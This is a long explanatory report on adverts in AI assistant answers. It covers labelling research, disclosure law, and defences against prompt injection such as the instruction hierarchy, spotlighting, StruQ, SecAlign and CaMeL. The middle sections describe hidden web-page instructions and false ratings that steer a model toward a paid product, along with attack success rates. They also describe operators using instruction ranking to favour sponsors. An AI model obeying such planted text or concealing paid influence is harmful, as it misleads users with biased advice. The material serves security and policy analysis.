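Without a label, raters preferred the advert late in the answer. With a label, they preferred it after the answer, which is where ChatGPT puts its adverts. The preference is moderate. Leaving out ties, the scores imply that a rater would choose a labelled advert after the answer over one late in the answer about 59% of the time:

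$$\frac{0.364}{0.364 + 0.252} \approx 0.59$$

The raters' answers can't show how many ordinary readers would have noticed the adverts, because the raters knew that each reply contained one and an attention check asked them which version placed it earlier. Both of the positions they preferred had the lowest scores for being easy to notice, so a company that put adverts where readers liked them best would be putting them where readers were least likely to spot them. When raters favoured one reply overall, they chose the one with the more noticeable advert only about a third of the time.

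The raters were students and researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and China, so they may be better at spotting adverts than most people. Their number is unclear because the paper gives 12 in one place and lists 32 and 30 in another.

The researchers also tested whether language models could stand in for the raters. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly predicted a rater's choice (one version, the other, or a tie) 44–48% of the time with labels and 46–50% without, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some of the errors may reflect disagreement among people, since the researchers did not establish how well one person could predict another's choice. But even the most consistent model also gave inconsistent verdicts about a quarter of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two replies.

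Most of the models greatly overestimated how much people like adverts placed after the answer. Going by its scores, Claude Opus 4.6 would choose a labelled advert there over one late in the answer about 95% of the time, compared with 59% for people. A developer who relied on it would think people's preference was much clearer than it is. Training on the human ratings helped, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, reached 51% with labels and 56% without, which is better than any of the leading models but still a poor substitute for asking people.

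### What a label cannot cover in an assistant's answer

In *LLMAdBench* the advert is a complete sentence added to a finished answer, so a label can cover every paid word. An advert woven into an answer is harder to label. Suppose someone asks for a hotel in Lisbon, and a hotel by the river has paid to be recommended. The assistant might begin by saying that the best part of a visit is being near the water, then name the hotel with a "Sponsored" label beside it. The label is accurate, but it doesn't cover the sentence about the water, which does much to persuade the user to choose that hotel.

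The platform could label the whole answer instead. But the label would then cover the metro directions and the weather advice as well as the sentence about the water, and the reader wouldn't know which parts to discount.

Labelling adverts is harder in spoken answers, because the assistant has to say the label aloud and a listener who misses it can't glance back. A different voice could mark off a separate advert, as in radio commercials, but it would not help with a slant that runs through the whole reply. None of the experiments described here tested labels in speech.

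A label can also get lost as the conversation goes on. If the traveller asks which of the hotels is best for children, the assistant may repeat the paid recommendation without the label. The application could label later sentences too, but it would need to identify which of them depended on the paid one. The label may also be lost if the traveller copies the answer into an email.

Advertisers could pay for omissions, which leave nothing in the answer to label. A hotel could pay for an assistant not to mention a cheaper rival or the street noise at night. The reader would see no advert and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

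Adverts in tool results seldom have labels. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that disclosure rules assume the user sees each advert next to its label, but the model may leave the label out when it writes its answer.

### Whether a label changes what people do

A label that people see and understand can still have no effect if it tells them something they already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults to discuss a policy with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that aim. One group got no disclosure. A second saw, before and during the chat, a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

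Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI notice. Of the people shown the notice, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but at least 98% of people in every group, including those shown no notice, knew they were talking to an AI. When people were shown the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much.

The people who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. The researchers disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which of these mattered. The effect might fade as people get used to such notices. The conversations were also about politics, and people may be readier to resist persuasion about politics than when choosing a hotel.

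In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that a warning and a "Sponsored" label had no clear effect on readers' choices. Many people in Tang and colleagues' study never noticed the label.

General warnings may change what people think of a chatbot without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but did not detectably change how sure they were of being in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A banner that also warned that such agreement can harm relationships did no better. The experiment could not rule out a small effect on people's certainty, but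 it found no sign of a useful one.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give people "a false sense of protection". Someone who reads the banner may feel suitably cautious and still follow the advice.

The results may differ because the political notice was specific. It told people what this chatbot would argue and how, while the banner described something that chatbots may do. If this explanation is right, a standing notice that an assistant's answers "may include promotions" would achieve little. A better label would say, for example, that a hotel paid for the recommendation and that the operator told the assistant to emphasise the hotel's strengths. No study has yet tested that wording on adverts.

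### What the law requires

The main rule in the United States is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decision to buy or use a product. The FTC's 2015 policy applies this test to adverts that look like something else. According to the passage Xu and colleagues quote, such an advert is deceptive if people can't identify it as advertising and it misleads them into thinking it is impartial or comes from somebody other than the advertiser.

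An unlabelled advert in an assistant's answer seems to fit that description well, since people take the answer to be independent advice. The FTC's 2013 letters to search engines may apply more broadly. They treat including or ranking a result "in whole or in part, based on payment" as a form of advertising, which would cover a travel assistant that puts certain flights first because they earn it a commission. But the letters were about search results and are not a ruling on assistants. Either document is harder to apply to a manufacturer that pays for treadmills in general to be mentioned more often, because the answer might never name its brand.

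Under its guidelines, the FTC judges whether a label is clear and conspicuous by its wording, placement, prominence, closeness to the claim, and whether anything distracts from it. These factors cover the first three steps a label has to get through, but the guidelines don't require evidence that the label changes what people do. In a response that Sahni and Nair quote, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, called part of the 2015 guidance "overly prescriptive" and saw no compelling evidence for preferring some words over others. The Zomato results give that view some support for "Ad" and "Sponsored", but the research on news articles does not support it for vaguer phrases such as "brand voice".

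*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to let users identify each advert and see on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it, the main reasons they are seeing it, and how to change the relevant settings. Platforms must also let users declare when content they post is commercial.

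These duties depend on the Act's definition of an advert, which requires the platform to receive payment specifically for promoting the message. ChatGPT's separate adverts match this part of the definition. Web pages that a hotel pays a consultant to rewrite do not, and neither does a server owner's affiliate link in a tool result, because the assistant's maker receives nothing in either case. The duties may also not apply to assistants, because the Act treats online platforms as a type of hosting service, and an assistant that writes a new, private reply for each user is not obviously a hosting service.

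Advertising rules can miss promotions that a platform isn't paid to show, as a study of TikTok found. Solarova and colleagues ran three pairs of simulated accounts for ten days, each pairing a minor with an adult who had the same interests. The adverts that TikTok sold showed no sign of targeting the minors' interests, in line with the DSA's ban on using profiles to advertise to children. Promotional videos from influencers and brands fell outside the DSA's definition of advertising, and they matched the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as formal adverts matched those of adults. Three pairs is a small sample, but the same gap in the definition would apply to an assistant.

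EU consumer law fills part of this gap, because it applies whoever receives the payment. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans hidden marketing and bans traders from falsely presenting themselves as acting for non-commercial purposes. A 2019 amendment, Directive 2019/2161, requires traders who provide results for a consumer's search query to clearly disclose any paid advert, or any payment made specifically to rank a product higher. An assistant that lists five hotels in order is doing something very similar to providing search results. If it recommends a single hotel in a paragraph, there is no ranked list, so a company could argue that this rule doesn't apply, though the ban on hidden marketing still might.

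Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has also required chatbot providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The duty does not cover who is paying for the system's recommendations. Telling people what kind of system they were dealing with made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require adverts to name their sponsor and, where the advertiser uses personal data to target people, to explain how.

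### A minimum standard or a burden on users

The case for requiring labels is strong even if they protect only some readers. A label costs little to add, and in the search experiment the people who knew least about the internet gained the most from a plain one. A requirement also gives regulators a rule they can enforce, since a missing label is much easier to prove than a biased recommendation. If Sahni and Nair are right, labels should do little harm to honest advertisers, because people who recognise an advert may still want the product.

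The argument against relying on labels is that readers have to work out how a payment affected an answer, when the operator already knows who paid and what it told the model to do. Someone asking an assistant about a loan would have to notice the label, identify which sentences the payment had affected, and guess what the answer would have been without it. The research on search pages suggests that people who know little about advertising are the least able to do this. A label can also help the operator avoid blame, because the operator can point to it when a customer complains.

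These two positions are compatible. A rule can require labels and still forbid an assistant from recommending a payday lender to someone in distress, even if the advert is clearly marked. The evidence also favours labels that name the payer and explain what the payment bought, although companies have a commercial reason to resist them. In the political experiment, disclosing the instructions halved their persuasive effect and made people support stronger penalties for the campaign responsible.

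A more informative label also depends more on the honesty of the company that writes it. The company could disclose a payment but leave out an instruction to criticise rival products, and no reader could tell. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, which would mean giving an outside auditor access to the system prompt and the advertising contracts.

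## Stopping untrusted text from steering the model

Someone with access to the system prompt and the advertising contracts won't see instructions hidden in a web page, so an assistant has to be able to read web pages without obeying instructions in them.

### One stream of text

A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's question and the text of any web pages as a single sequence of tokens. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) trace prompt injection to this arrangement, because nothing in the sequence reliably separates the designers' instructions from material the model should only read. A page can cause problems even without malicious intent, when a model acts on an instruction meant for human visitors.

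Databases had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a database command into a web form that asked for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model can't use exactly the same solution, because it has to understand a camera review to summarise it, and it also picks up instructions by understanding text. Developers put markers between the parts of the input, but the model has to learn from training what the markers mean.

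### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to weight instructions by their source. The system message ranked highest, followed by the user's message, then tool results and web pages.

In some training examples, the instructions were compatible. For example, the researchers split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, put the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to follow them all. In other examples, a lower-ranked message contradicted a higher one, and the model learned to reply as if it had never seen the lower one. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page as one to ignore. They had another model write these instructions, including one to link to a certain website in the reply, which is much like what an advertiser would want.

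Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write a later version of the rule as a formula. It has four ranks: system (the model provider's own rules), developer (the operator's), user and tool. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $C_i$ be the replies that the source at rank $i$ would accept. Working down from the top, the model narrows the set wherever it can:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if at least one reply is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

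Suppose a user asks for a camera under $700, and a web page contains an instruction to recommend Camera A. If Camera A costs $900, the instruction conflicts with the request and the model ignores it. If it costs $650, the instruction doesn't conflict, and the formula taken literally lets the page choose the camera. Asking for the *best* camera under $700 doesn't fully solve this, because the model then has to judge which camera is best, and the page may contain false claims about that. Wallace and colleagues' blanket rule for web pages stops the model from following the instruction even when it fits the request, but also makes the model ignore harmless instructions.

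Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that wrote, tested and revised lower-ranked messages. A short program checked whether each reply followed the higher-ranked rule. The model's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its score on difficult science questions stayed the same, but its win rate in ordinary chats against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. In the 2024 experiment, the main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

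Other researchers are still changing the training method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and treats breaking a top-ranked rule as a worse error than breaking a low-ranked one. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds its training examples from text-processing instructions that software can carry out, so the software can generate the replies.

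Training of this kind makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a web page, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them in any given reply. Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who tested an early model with this protection and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

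### How current models score

Recent models do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. It resisted 99.79% of attacks placed in third-party content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about 21 of every 10,000 such attacks would succeed. These results may overstate the model's resistance, because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in the tests.

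An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack got through 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of attempts matters for promotion because a seller can publish as many pages as it likes.

Results also vary with what the assistant is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with safeguards on, there was a 57.1% chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages describe results in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

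None of these figures measures how often a web page can bias a model's recommendation. Gray Swan's attacks tried to make the model steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Resistance to those attacks probably carries over to biased recommendations to some extent. But recommending one camera instead of another departs much less from the user's request, so it gives the model less evidence of an attack.

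### Marking outside text

Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, left the model alone and changed how outside text looks to it. They call this *spotlighting*, and they tested three versions:

- *Delimiting* puts a symbol before and after the outside text, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything in between.
- *Datamarking* puts a symbol between all the words, so "a light camera" becomes "a^light^camera".
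- *Encoding* rewrites the whole text in a standard code such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads.

The test used 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed it in about 60% of cases, and telling the model to ignore instructions in the document barely helped. Delimiting cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% for summarising and 8.0% for answering questions. Encoding cut it to 0% and 1.8% respectively.

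Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests. Encoding greatly reduced the performance of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 could mostly handle the encoded text. Both models date from 2023 and the attack was simple, so these percentages are now outdated.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a later version of spotlighting for email, which inserts a marker every eight characters. Hines and colleagues had explained spotlighting as a signal of where text came from. The Gemini researchers found that it works mainly by breaking up the wording of the attack, and they expected it to be weaker in some languages. Under either explanation, spotlighting offers no guarantee, and it does very little to reduce the influence of a page that only praises its product, because the model can still read the praise.

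### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (2024) comes closer to the database solution. Its front end, which is ordinary software, puts the developer's instruction in one part of a structured query and the outside text in another. The researchers then tune a model to take instructions only from the first part. *SecAlign* (2024) starts with a model that already follows instructions and shows it two replies to the same input, one that carries out the original task and one that obeys an instruction planted in the input. It then uses *preference training* to make the first reply more likely.

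The front end can guarantee that a camera page arrives in the data part, but whether the model ignores instructions in that page still depends on its training.

Both papers reported strong protection with little loss of quality, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) got much worse results when it tested the released models on more varied tasks. In earlier tests, an existing type of attack had succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign, but here it succeeded more than 80% of the time against StruQ on two benchmarks and 72% of the time against SecAlign on one of them. The StruQ model's answers also won only 36.42% of comparisons with those of the Llama model it was based on. Equal quality would give about 50%, so the protection reduced quality more than the first paper suggested.

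These were small open models, so the numbers should not be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. But determined attackers have defeated many defences that rely on the model itself to recognise an instruction.

### Letting a restricted model do the reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that someone will eventually fool the model and ask what ordinary code can prevent afterwards. Their principle is that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

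| Design | How it works | What untrusted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, but the assistant can't discuss what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as a number | Distort the result for that document |
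| Dual LLM | A planner directs the work without seeing untrusted text, and a reader with no tools extracts what it needs | Distort what the reader extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program that calls readers where necessary | Distort values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Distort the search based on that message |

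CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines a planner and a reader with strict tracking of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design. If a user asked it to buy the highest-rated camera under $700 from four product pages, it would work roughly like this:

1. The planner, which sees the user's request but none of the pages, writes a short program. The program gets the price, weight and rating from each page, drops cameras over $700, and orders the one with the highest rating.
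2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the reader to extract the three values from each page.
3. The interpreter stores each value with a tag that records its source and controls its use.
4. Before placing the order, the interpreter checks the tags against written policies.

An instruction hidden on a page can reach only the reader. It can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before the page was opened. This guarantee about which actions can run holds even if the instruction completely controls the reader's output, but it doesn't cover the values the reader returns.

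An assistant protected by CaMeL finishes fewer tasks. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) put its completion rate at 67% on AgentDojo, a test for assistants that use tools such as email and calendars. They don't give a rate for the same model without CaMeL, so the size of the drop is unclear. They attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They also estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

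Writing a program in advance is especially awkward for an assistant that operates a computer, because it must decide what to do before seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives for whatever might appear. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Pages could still steer the program down the wrong branch by deceiving the model reading the screen, for example with an advert disguised as a cookie notice.

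*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a smaller loss of usefulness from a different set of limits enforced by code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo, usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person who approved actions that needed permission. Real people may make worse decisions than the simulated person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users approve unsafe actions.

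### A camera page with a false rating

Suppose the user wants advice on the best-rated camera under $700. Camera A's page contains a hidden order to recommend it, its true price of $650, and a false rating of 4.9, when buyers gave it 3.8. Camera B costs $680 and has an accurate rating of 4.5, and the other two cameras have lower ratings.

A restricted reader returns only price, weight and rating, as numbers. The hidden instruction is dropped because no field can hold it, but the false rating of 4.9 is a number, so it gets through. The program compares it with Camera B's 4.5 and picks Camera A, although Camera B would have won if the true rating had been used. The assistant then tells the user that Camera A has the highest rating.

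Every part of the system worked as designed. The source tags don't help here, because CaMeL checks them when a program calls a tool, and this user asked only for advice. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the assistant's final output. They propose an extra check for suspicious links and leftover instructions, but it would miss a false rating, which contains neither.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a similar example, an assistant that screens job applications. A CV can't control the planner, but it can still cause the model that reads it to report too many years of experience. In their design for a product recommender, a malicious review can score well in every category, but so could a convincing favourable review. This is a good result for a security engineer because the attacker is left with ordinary lying, but such lies are a large part of the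 problem for someone trying to keep promotion out of an assistant's advice.

These defences separate instructions from data, but much promotion reaches the model as data. The company websites that put their own products at the top of rankings contain no instructions to remove, and neither do pages rewritten to win citations.

Fixed fields block promotion that works through wording alone. The competing products in Kong and colleagues' test were nearly identical, so a reader that returned only specifications and prices would have given the assistant almost no basis for choosing one over another. But the user would learn nothing about how a camera feels in the hand, and somebody has to decide in advance which fields matter. Sellers would also have more reason to inflate the numbers, and some standard GEO methods already involve inventing statistics.

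### Checking the data

A false rating is easier to catch when the assistant has other ratings to compare it with. Suppose it finds five ratings for Camera A: 3.7, 3.8, 3.8, 3.9 and the seller's false 4.9. The average is 4.02, but the median, the middle value, is 3.8. The seller would have to corrupt three of the five ratings to move the median to 4.9.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this general approach for product reviews. A separate model reads each review and reduces it to fixed categories, and a final step combines the results so that no single review has too much influence. One review then can't discredit another product or change how the assistant reads other reviews. This follows from the design, but the researchers did not measure how well the design resists a seller who posts fifty fake reviews.

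Cross-checking depends on the sources being independent. The BBC journalist's invented hot dog contest looked better supported once other pages repeated it, though they all went back to the same joke. If three shops copy the manufacturer's figure of 4.9, the median is 4.9 and the assistant appears to have good evidence. Cross-checks can also fail for technical reasons. Foerster and colleagues compared the reader's output with the page's code and with another model's judgement, and concluded that such checks can lower the risk but not eliminate it.

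An assistant could also give some sources more weight. With a weight of 0.9 for an independent test that scored Camera A at 3.8 and 0.1 for the seller's 4.9, the combined rating is

$$0.9 \times 3.8 + 0.1 \times 4.9 = 3.91$$

and Camera B wins again. CaMeL's tags would make this fairly easy to build, since they already record where each value came from. Choosing the weights is harder. A rule that trusts only established reviewers would shut out honest small ones, and a platform that sells cameras could give its own reviews the highest weight.

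When there is only one source, the assistant can at least say so, for example by writing that the manufacturer gives a rating of 4.9 and that it found no independent rating. This would probably do more than a general warning that ratings may be unreliable, since in the experiments on disclosure a specific notice reduced persuasion while vague banners did not. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider having the assistant cite a review for every advantage and drawback it lists. They note that citations help users check what the assistant wrote about the chosen product, but not why it rejected the others.

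None of the tests described above measured whether source weighting or stated uncertainty reduces promotion, so the case for both rests on reasoning. A simple experiment could put false ratings on some product pages and count how often each version of the assistant recommends those products.

### When the operator is the promoter

All four defences are designed to stop instructions from outsiders. If the operator itself favours sponsors, training a model to rank instructions can make it more likely to follow the operator's.

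In one of Wallace and colleagues' training examples, the system message sets up a chatbot that suggests hobbies. The user's message tells it to insist that people buy rare, expensive equipment from a partner retailer before starting any hobby. The correct reply is a refusal, because the order comes from a user and conflicts with the system message. If the operator had put the same order in the system message, the ranking would have supported following it.

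One of Guo and colleagues' training tasks is called "avoid-competitors". It belongs to a group that rewards the model for following a higher-ranked rule whatever a lower-ranked message contains. A rule to avoid competitors can be legitimate, but it also helps an operator who wants to keep a cheaper rival out of a comparison. After the training, GPT-5-Mini's score on conflicts between operator and user rose from 83% to 95%, while its score on conflicts between the model provider's rules and the operator's stayed at 86%.

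Restricted readers don't help either, because the planner trusts the operator's instructions. If the operator tells the planner to search only one booking service, its program will search only that service, and the interpreter will run the program correctly. CaMeL also trusts the user's first message, which Tallam and Miller list among its weaknesses. The "Summarize with AI" buttons found by Microsoft could exploit that trust.

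Ranking instructions can restrain an operator only if a higher-ranked rule forbids what the operator wants. OpenAI, for example, could require every assistant built on its models to disclose sponsorship, and under the formula that rule would override an operator's order to conceal it. But the 86% score suggests that the model would sometimes break the rule. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers writes the top-ranked instructions itself and can leave the rule out.

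## Keeping adverts and sources visibly apart from the answer

The application around a model is ordinary software, so it can display a required disclosure label even when the model leaves it out. Web browsers already restrict adverts in this way, with fixed rules that don't depend on the advertiser behaving well.

### How browsers contain adverts

A news site can put an advert in a *frame*, a rectangle on the page that holds a separate document. The browser applies the *same-origin rule*, which stops code from one origin reading or changing a document from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number, so the news site and the advertising company normally have different ones. Code in the advert's frame so can't rewrite a headline or read a password that the reader types into the news site.

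The rule doesn't help if the site pastes the advertising company's code into its own page, because the browser gives that code the same powers as the site's own. Adding a *sandbox* setting to a frame blocks pop-ups, forms and automatic redirects unless the site permits them. A site can also accept only adverts written in restricted code. ADsafe, a cut-down version of JavaScript, left out the features an advert would need to interfere with the rest of the page.

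Adverts in a separate slot need little of this if they contain no code. OpenAI builds each ChatGPT advert from fixed fields, such as a headline and an image. AI Beat (2026) summarises a technical analysis from April, which found that adverts reached the browser in the same data stream as the answer, mixed in with its text. But they arrived as structured objects, so the application could tell them apart from the model's words. The images came from OpenAI's servers, not the merchants', which should prevent a merchant from swapping a picture after review.

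Other browser protections don't carry over to AI assistants. The same-origin rule separates two documents, but a model's input is a single text with no boundary for a browser to enforce. In a test by Pouryousef and colleagues, EasyList, a widely used advert blocklist, matched only 4.5% of the advert links in MCP tool results. Nearly half of the links started at the server owner's own address, so blocking them would also have blocked the server's ordinary content. Agents that open these links also lack browsers' defences against tracking through redirects.

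A frame also does not limit how persuasive an advert can be, because it confines only the code. *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that OpenAI can now rewrite advertisers' headlines, adjust the addresses their adverts link to and translate their text. The Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로* (최, 2026) adds that OpenAI is introducing a feature to adapt advertising copy to the conversation. An advert inside a frame could therefore address a worry the reader has just described. Its wording may also differ from what the advertiser submitted, so checking the original copy before launch would reveal less about what readers see.

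### Writing the answer first

A stricter design would protect the answer by fixing the order of events. If someone asks for a hotel in Lisbon, it works like this:

1. The model writes its answer without access to adverts, bids or any list of advertisers.
2. The application stores the finished text with the time and a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word.
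3. The application sends the advertising system a broad description, such as "hotels, Lisbon, English". The system chooses an advert or decides to show none.
4. The application draws the advert below the answer from fixed fields and adds the label itself.

This order works only if the advert is a separate unit. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) contrasts designs that keep the advert separate with designs that bias the whole response in advertisers' interest. The second kind leaves no answer free of advertising to store.

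The table shows which data each side could receive.

| Data | Advertising system | Model that writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Broad topic, country and language | Yes | Yes |
| Warning that the subject is sensitive | Yes, to block adverts | Yes |
| Full conversation and saved memories | No | Yes |
| Bids, budgets and lists of advertisers | Yes | Never |
| Text and images of adverts | Yes | Only if the user asks about an advert |
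| Clicks and purchases | Yes | Never, including in training |

ChatGPT's advertising system receives more than this, including past chats and memories when personalisation is on. This mainly affects privacy, since the data goes to the advertising system rather than into the answer. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, Snyder recommends using the least specific information that keeps an advert relevant and limiting how long advertising topics persist. Snyder is a lawyer at the NAI, a self-regulatory body whose members include advertising technology companies, so the recommendation doesn't come from an opponent of advertising.

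ChatGPT also doesn't follow the order strictly. In the April analysis, adverts arrived while the model was still generating the answer. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a format in which an advert appears while ChatGPT is creating an image and disappears when the image is ready. OpenAI therefore relies on keeping the advert away from the model, which may protect a single answer just as well. But a fixed order would leave better evidence, because an auction that began at 10:00:05 can't have changed an answer stored at 10:00:04. However, the advert would appear slightly later, when some readers may have left.

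The stored answer doesn't show what influenced the model before it wrote. If a payment raised a hotel's page in the search index, the model could write its answer first and still recommend the hotel because of the payment. The ban on advertiser data has to cover the search index, the tools and the system prompt as well as the model.

Labels drawn by software can still be inconsistent. In May 2026 Snyder photographed a Volkswagen advert in ChatGPT that had a link to an explanation of adverts and personalisation. A Hilton advert had the "Sponsored" label but not the link.

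### Follow-up questions and memory

Adverts become harder to keep separate from the answer once a user selects "Ask ChatGPT" from an advert's menu. The user may want to know whether the advertised hotel is better than the one ChatGPT suggested, so the model needs access to both.

The application could copy the main conversation into a side conversation, add the advert there marked as the advertiser's claims, and send nothing back. The model could then compare the hotels without the advert affecting later answers in the main conversation. But the user could still paste something from the side conversation into the main one, and the application might not recognise where it came from.

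Many users won't open the menu. *LLMAdBench* notes that people tend to manage adverts by asking in the conversation. If a user types "is that hotel any good?" below an advert, a model that can't see the advert may assume they mean a hotel in its own answer. The developer could tell the model that the screen may contain adverts it can't see, without naming any, so that it can ask what the user means.

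An advert can also affect later chats through ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI promises that viewing, clicking, hiding or reporting an advert adds nothing to that memory. But an "Ask ChatGPT" conversation can stay in the chat history that later chats use. Deleting advertising data doesn't affect chats, so the conversation presumably remains. Months later, ChatGPT could repeat the hotel's selling points with no label. To prevent this, the application could exclude such conversations from memory by default, or store the advertiser's name with them and display it whenever the model uses them.

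### Sponsored agents and spoken answers

A conversation with a sponsored agent needs the same treatment. A label only at the top of the screen will scroll out of sight, so the application should put the advertiser's name beside every message. It should also keep the transcript out of ChatGPT's memory.

Keeping adverts visibly apart from the answer can't stop a user from repeating an advert's claim to the assistant. Someone might read a hotel's advert, return to ChatGPT and type, "The beach is five minutes away, so is this the best hotel?" The advertiser's claim is then part of the user's message, which developers train models to trust more than a web page.

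Reading an answer aloud can remove a boundary that is obvious on the screen. If the speech function reads everything in order, listeners hear the advert in the assistant's voice as the next sentence of the answer. The application can avoid this by sending only the stored answer to the speech function. For blind users, who can't see a coloured border, it also has to put the advert's label in the page's code, where screen-reading software can find it.

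### Training on clicks

When it launched adverts, OpenAI said it would use their early performance and user feedback to make them more relevant. That is reasonable for the models that choose adverts. Using the same data to help train the model that writes answers would breach the separation between adverts and answers, because that model could learn which answers lead to clicks.

Clicks can also influence the answers without entering the training data. Suppose a company tests two versions of its answer model, neither of which receives adverts as input, and users rate them equally. People click on 20 adverts per thousand conversations with version A and 24 with version B. If managers choose B for the extra clicks, they are selecting for whatever in its answers caused the difference, which might be a tendency to suggest purchases.

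To prevent this, the company would have to hide advertising income from the people who choose between answer models. It would also need to record their reasons, so that an auditor could check that the company had followed the rule.

### Labels for paid items in tool results

An assistant can't write its answer first when the answer depends on a tool. To recommend a hotel, for example, the model first needs a list of hotels, and any paid listings come with it. The model may disclose personal data even earlier, because it fills in the tool's search fields from the conversation. Pouryousef and colleagues warn that it can pass on the user's location or preferences before it has written any answer.

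They propose that servers attach a standard annotation to each advert in an MCP result, and that the application display this annotation beside the advert.

| Field | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored flag | Yes | Look for commission codes on items marked as unpaid |
| Advertiser | Hotel A | Compare with the owner of the linked site |
| Reason for selection | The user searched for Lisbon hotels | Search for another city and see whether the adverts change |
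| Commercial relationship | The server's owner earns commission | Look for a matching commission code |
| Link destination | Hotel A's booking page | Follow the link in a test |

Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that applications, and the directories that list MCP servers, compare each server's declarations of which items are paid with the affiliate codes and redirects in the links. Of the advert links they examined, 41.7% contained an affiliate code, so software could flag those items if a server had marked them as unpaid. The check would catch a smaller share in practice, because their census left out paid items with no visible sign of payment. Following links would reveal more, but test clicks can cost advertisers money.

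Some evidence favours structured fields. Adverts that already used them disclosed an average of 3.0 of the researchers' five elements, compared with 1.2 for adverts marked only in the text. Part of this gap is automatic, because the researchers counted a structured field as both a label and a separation from unpaid results.

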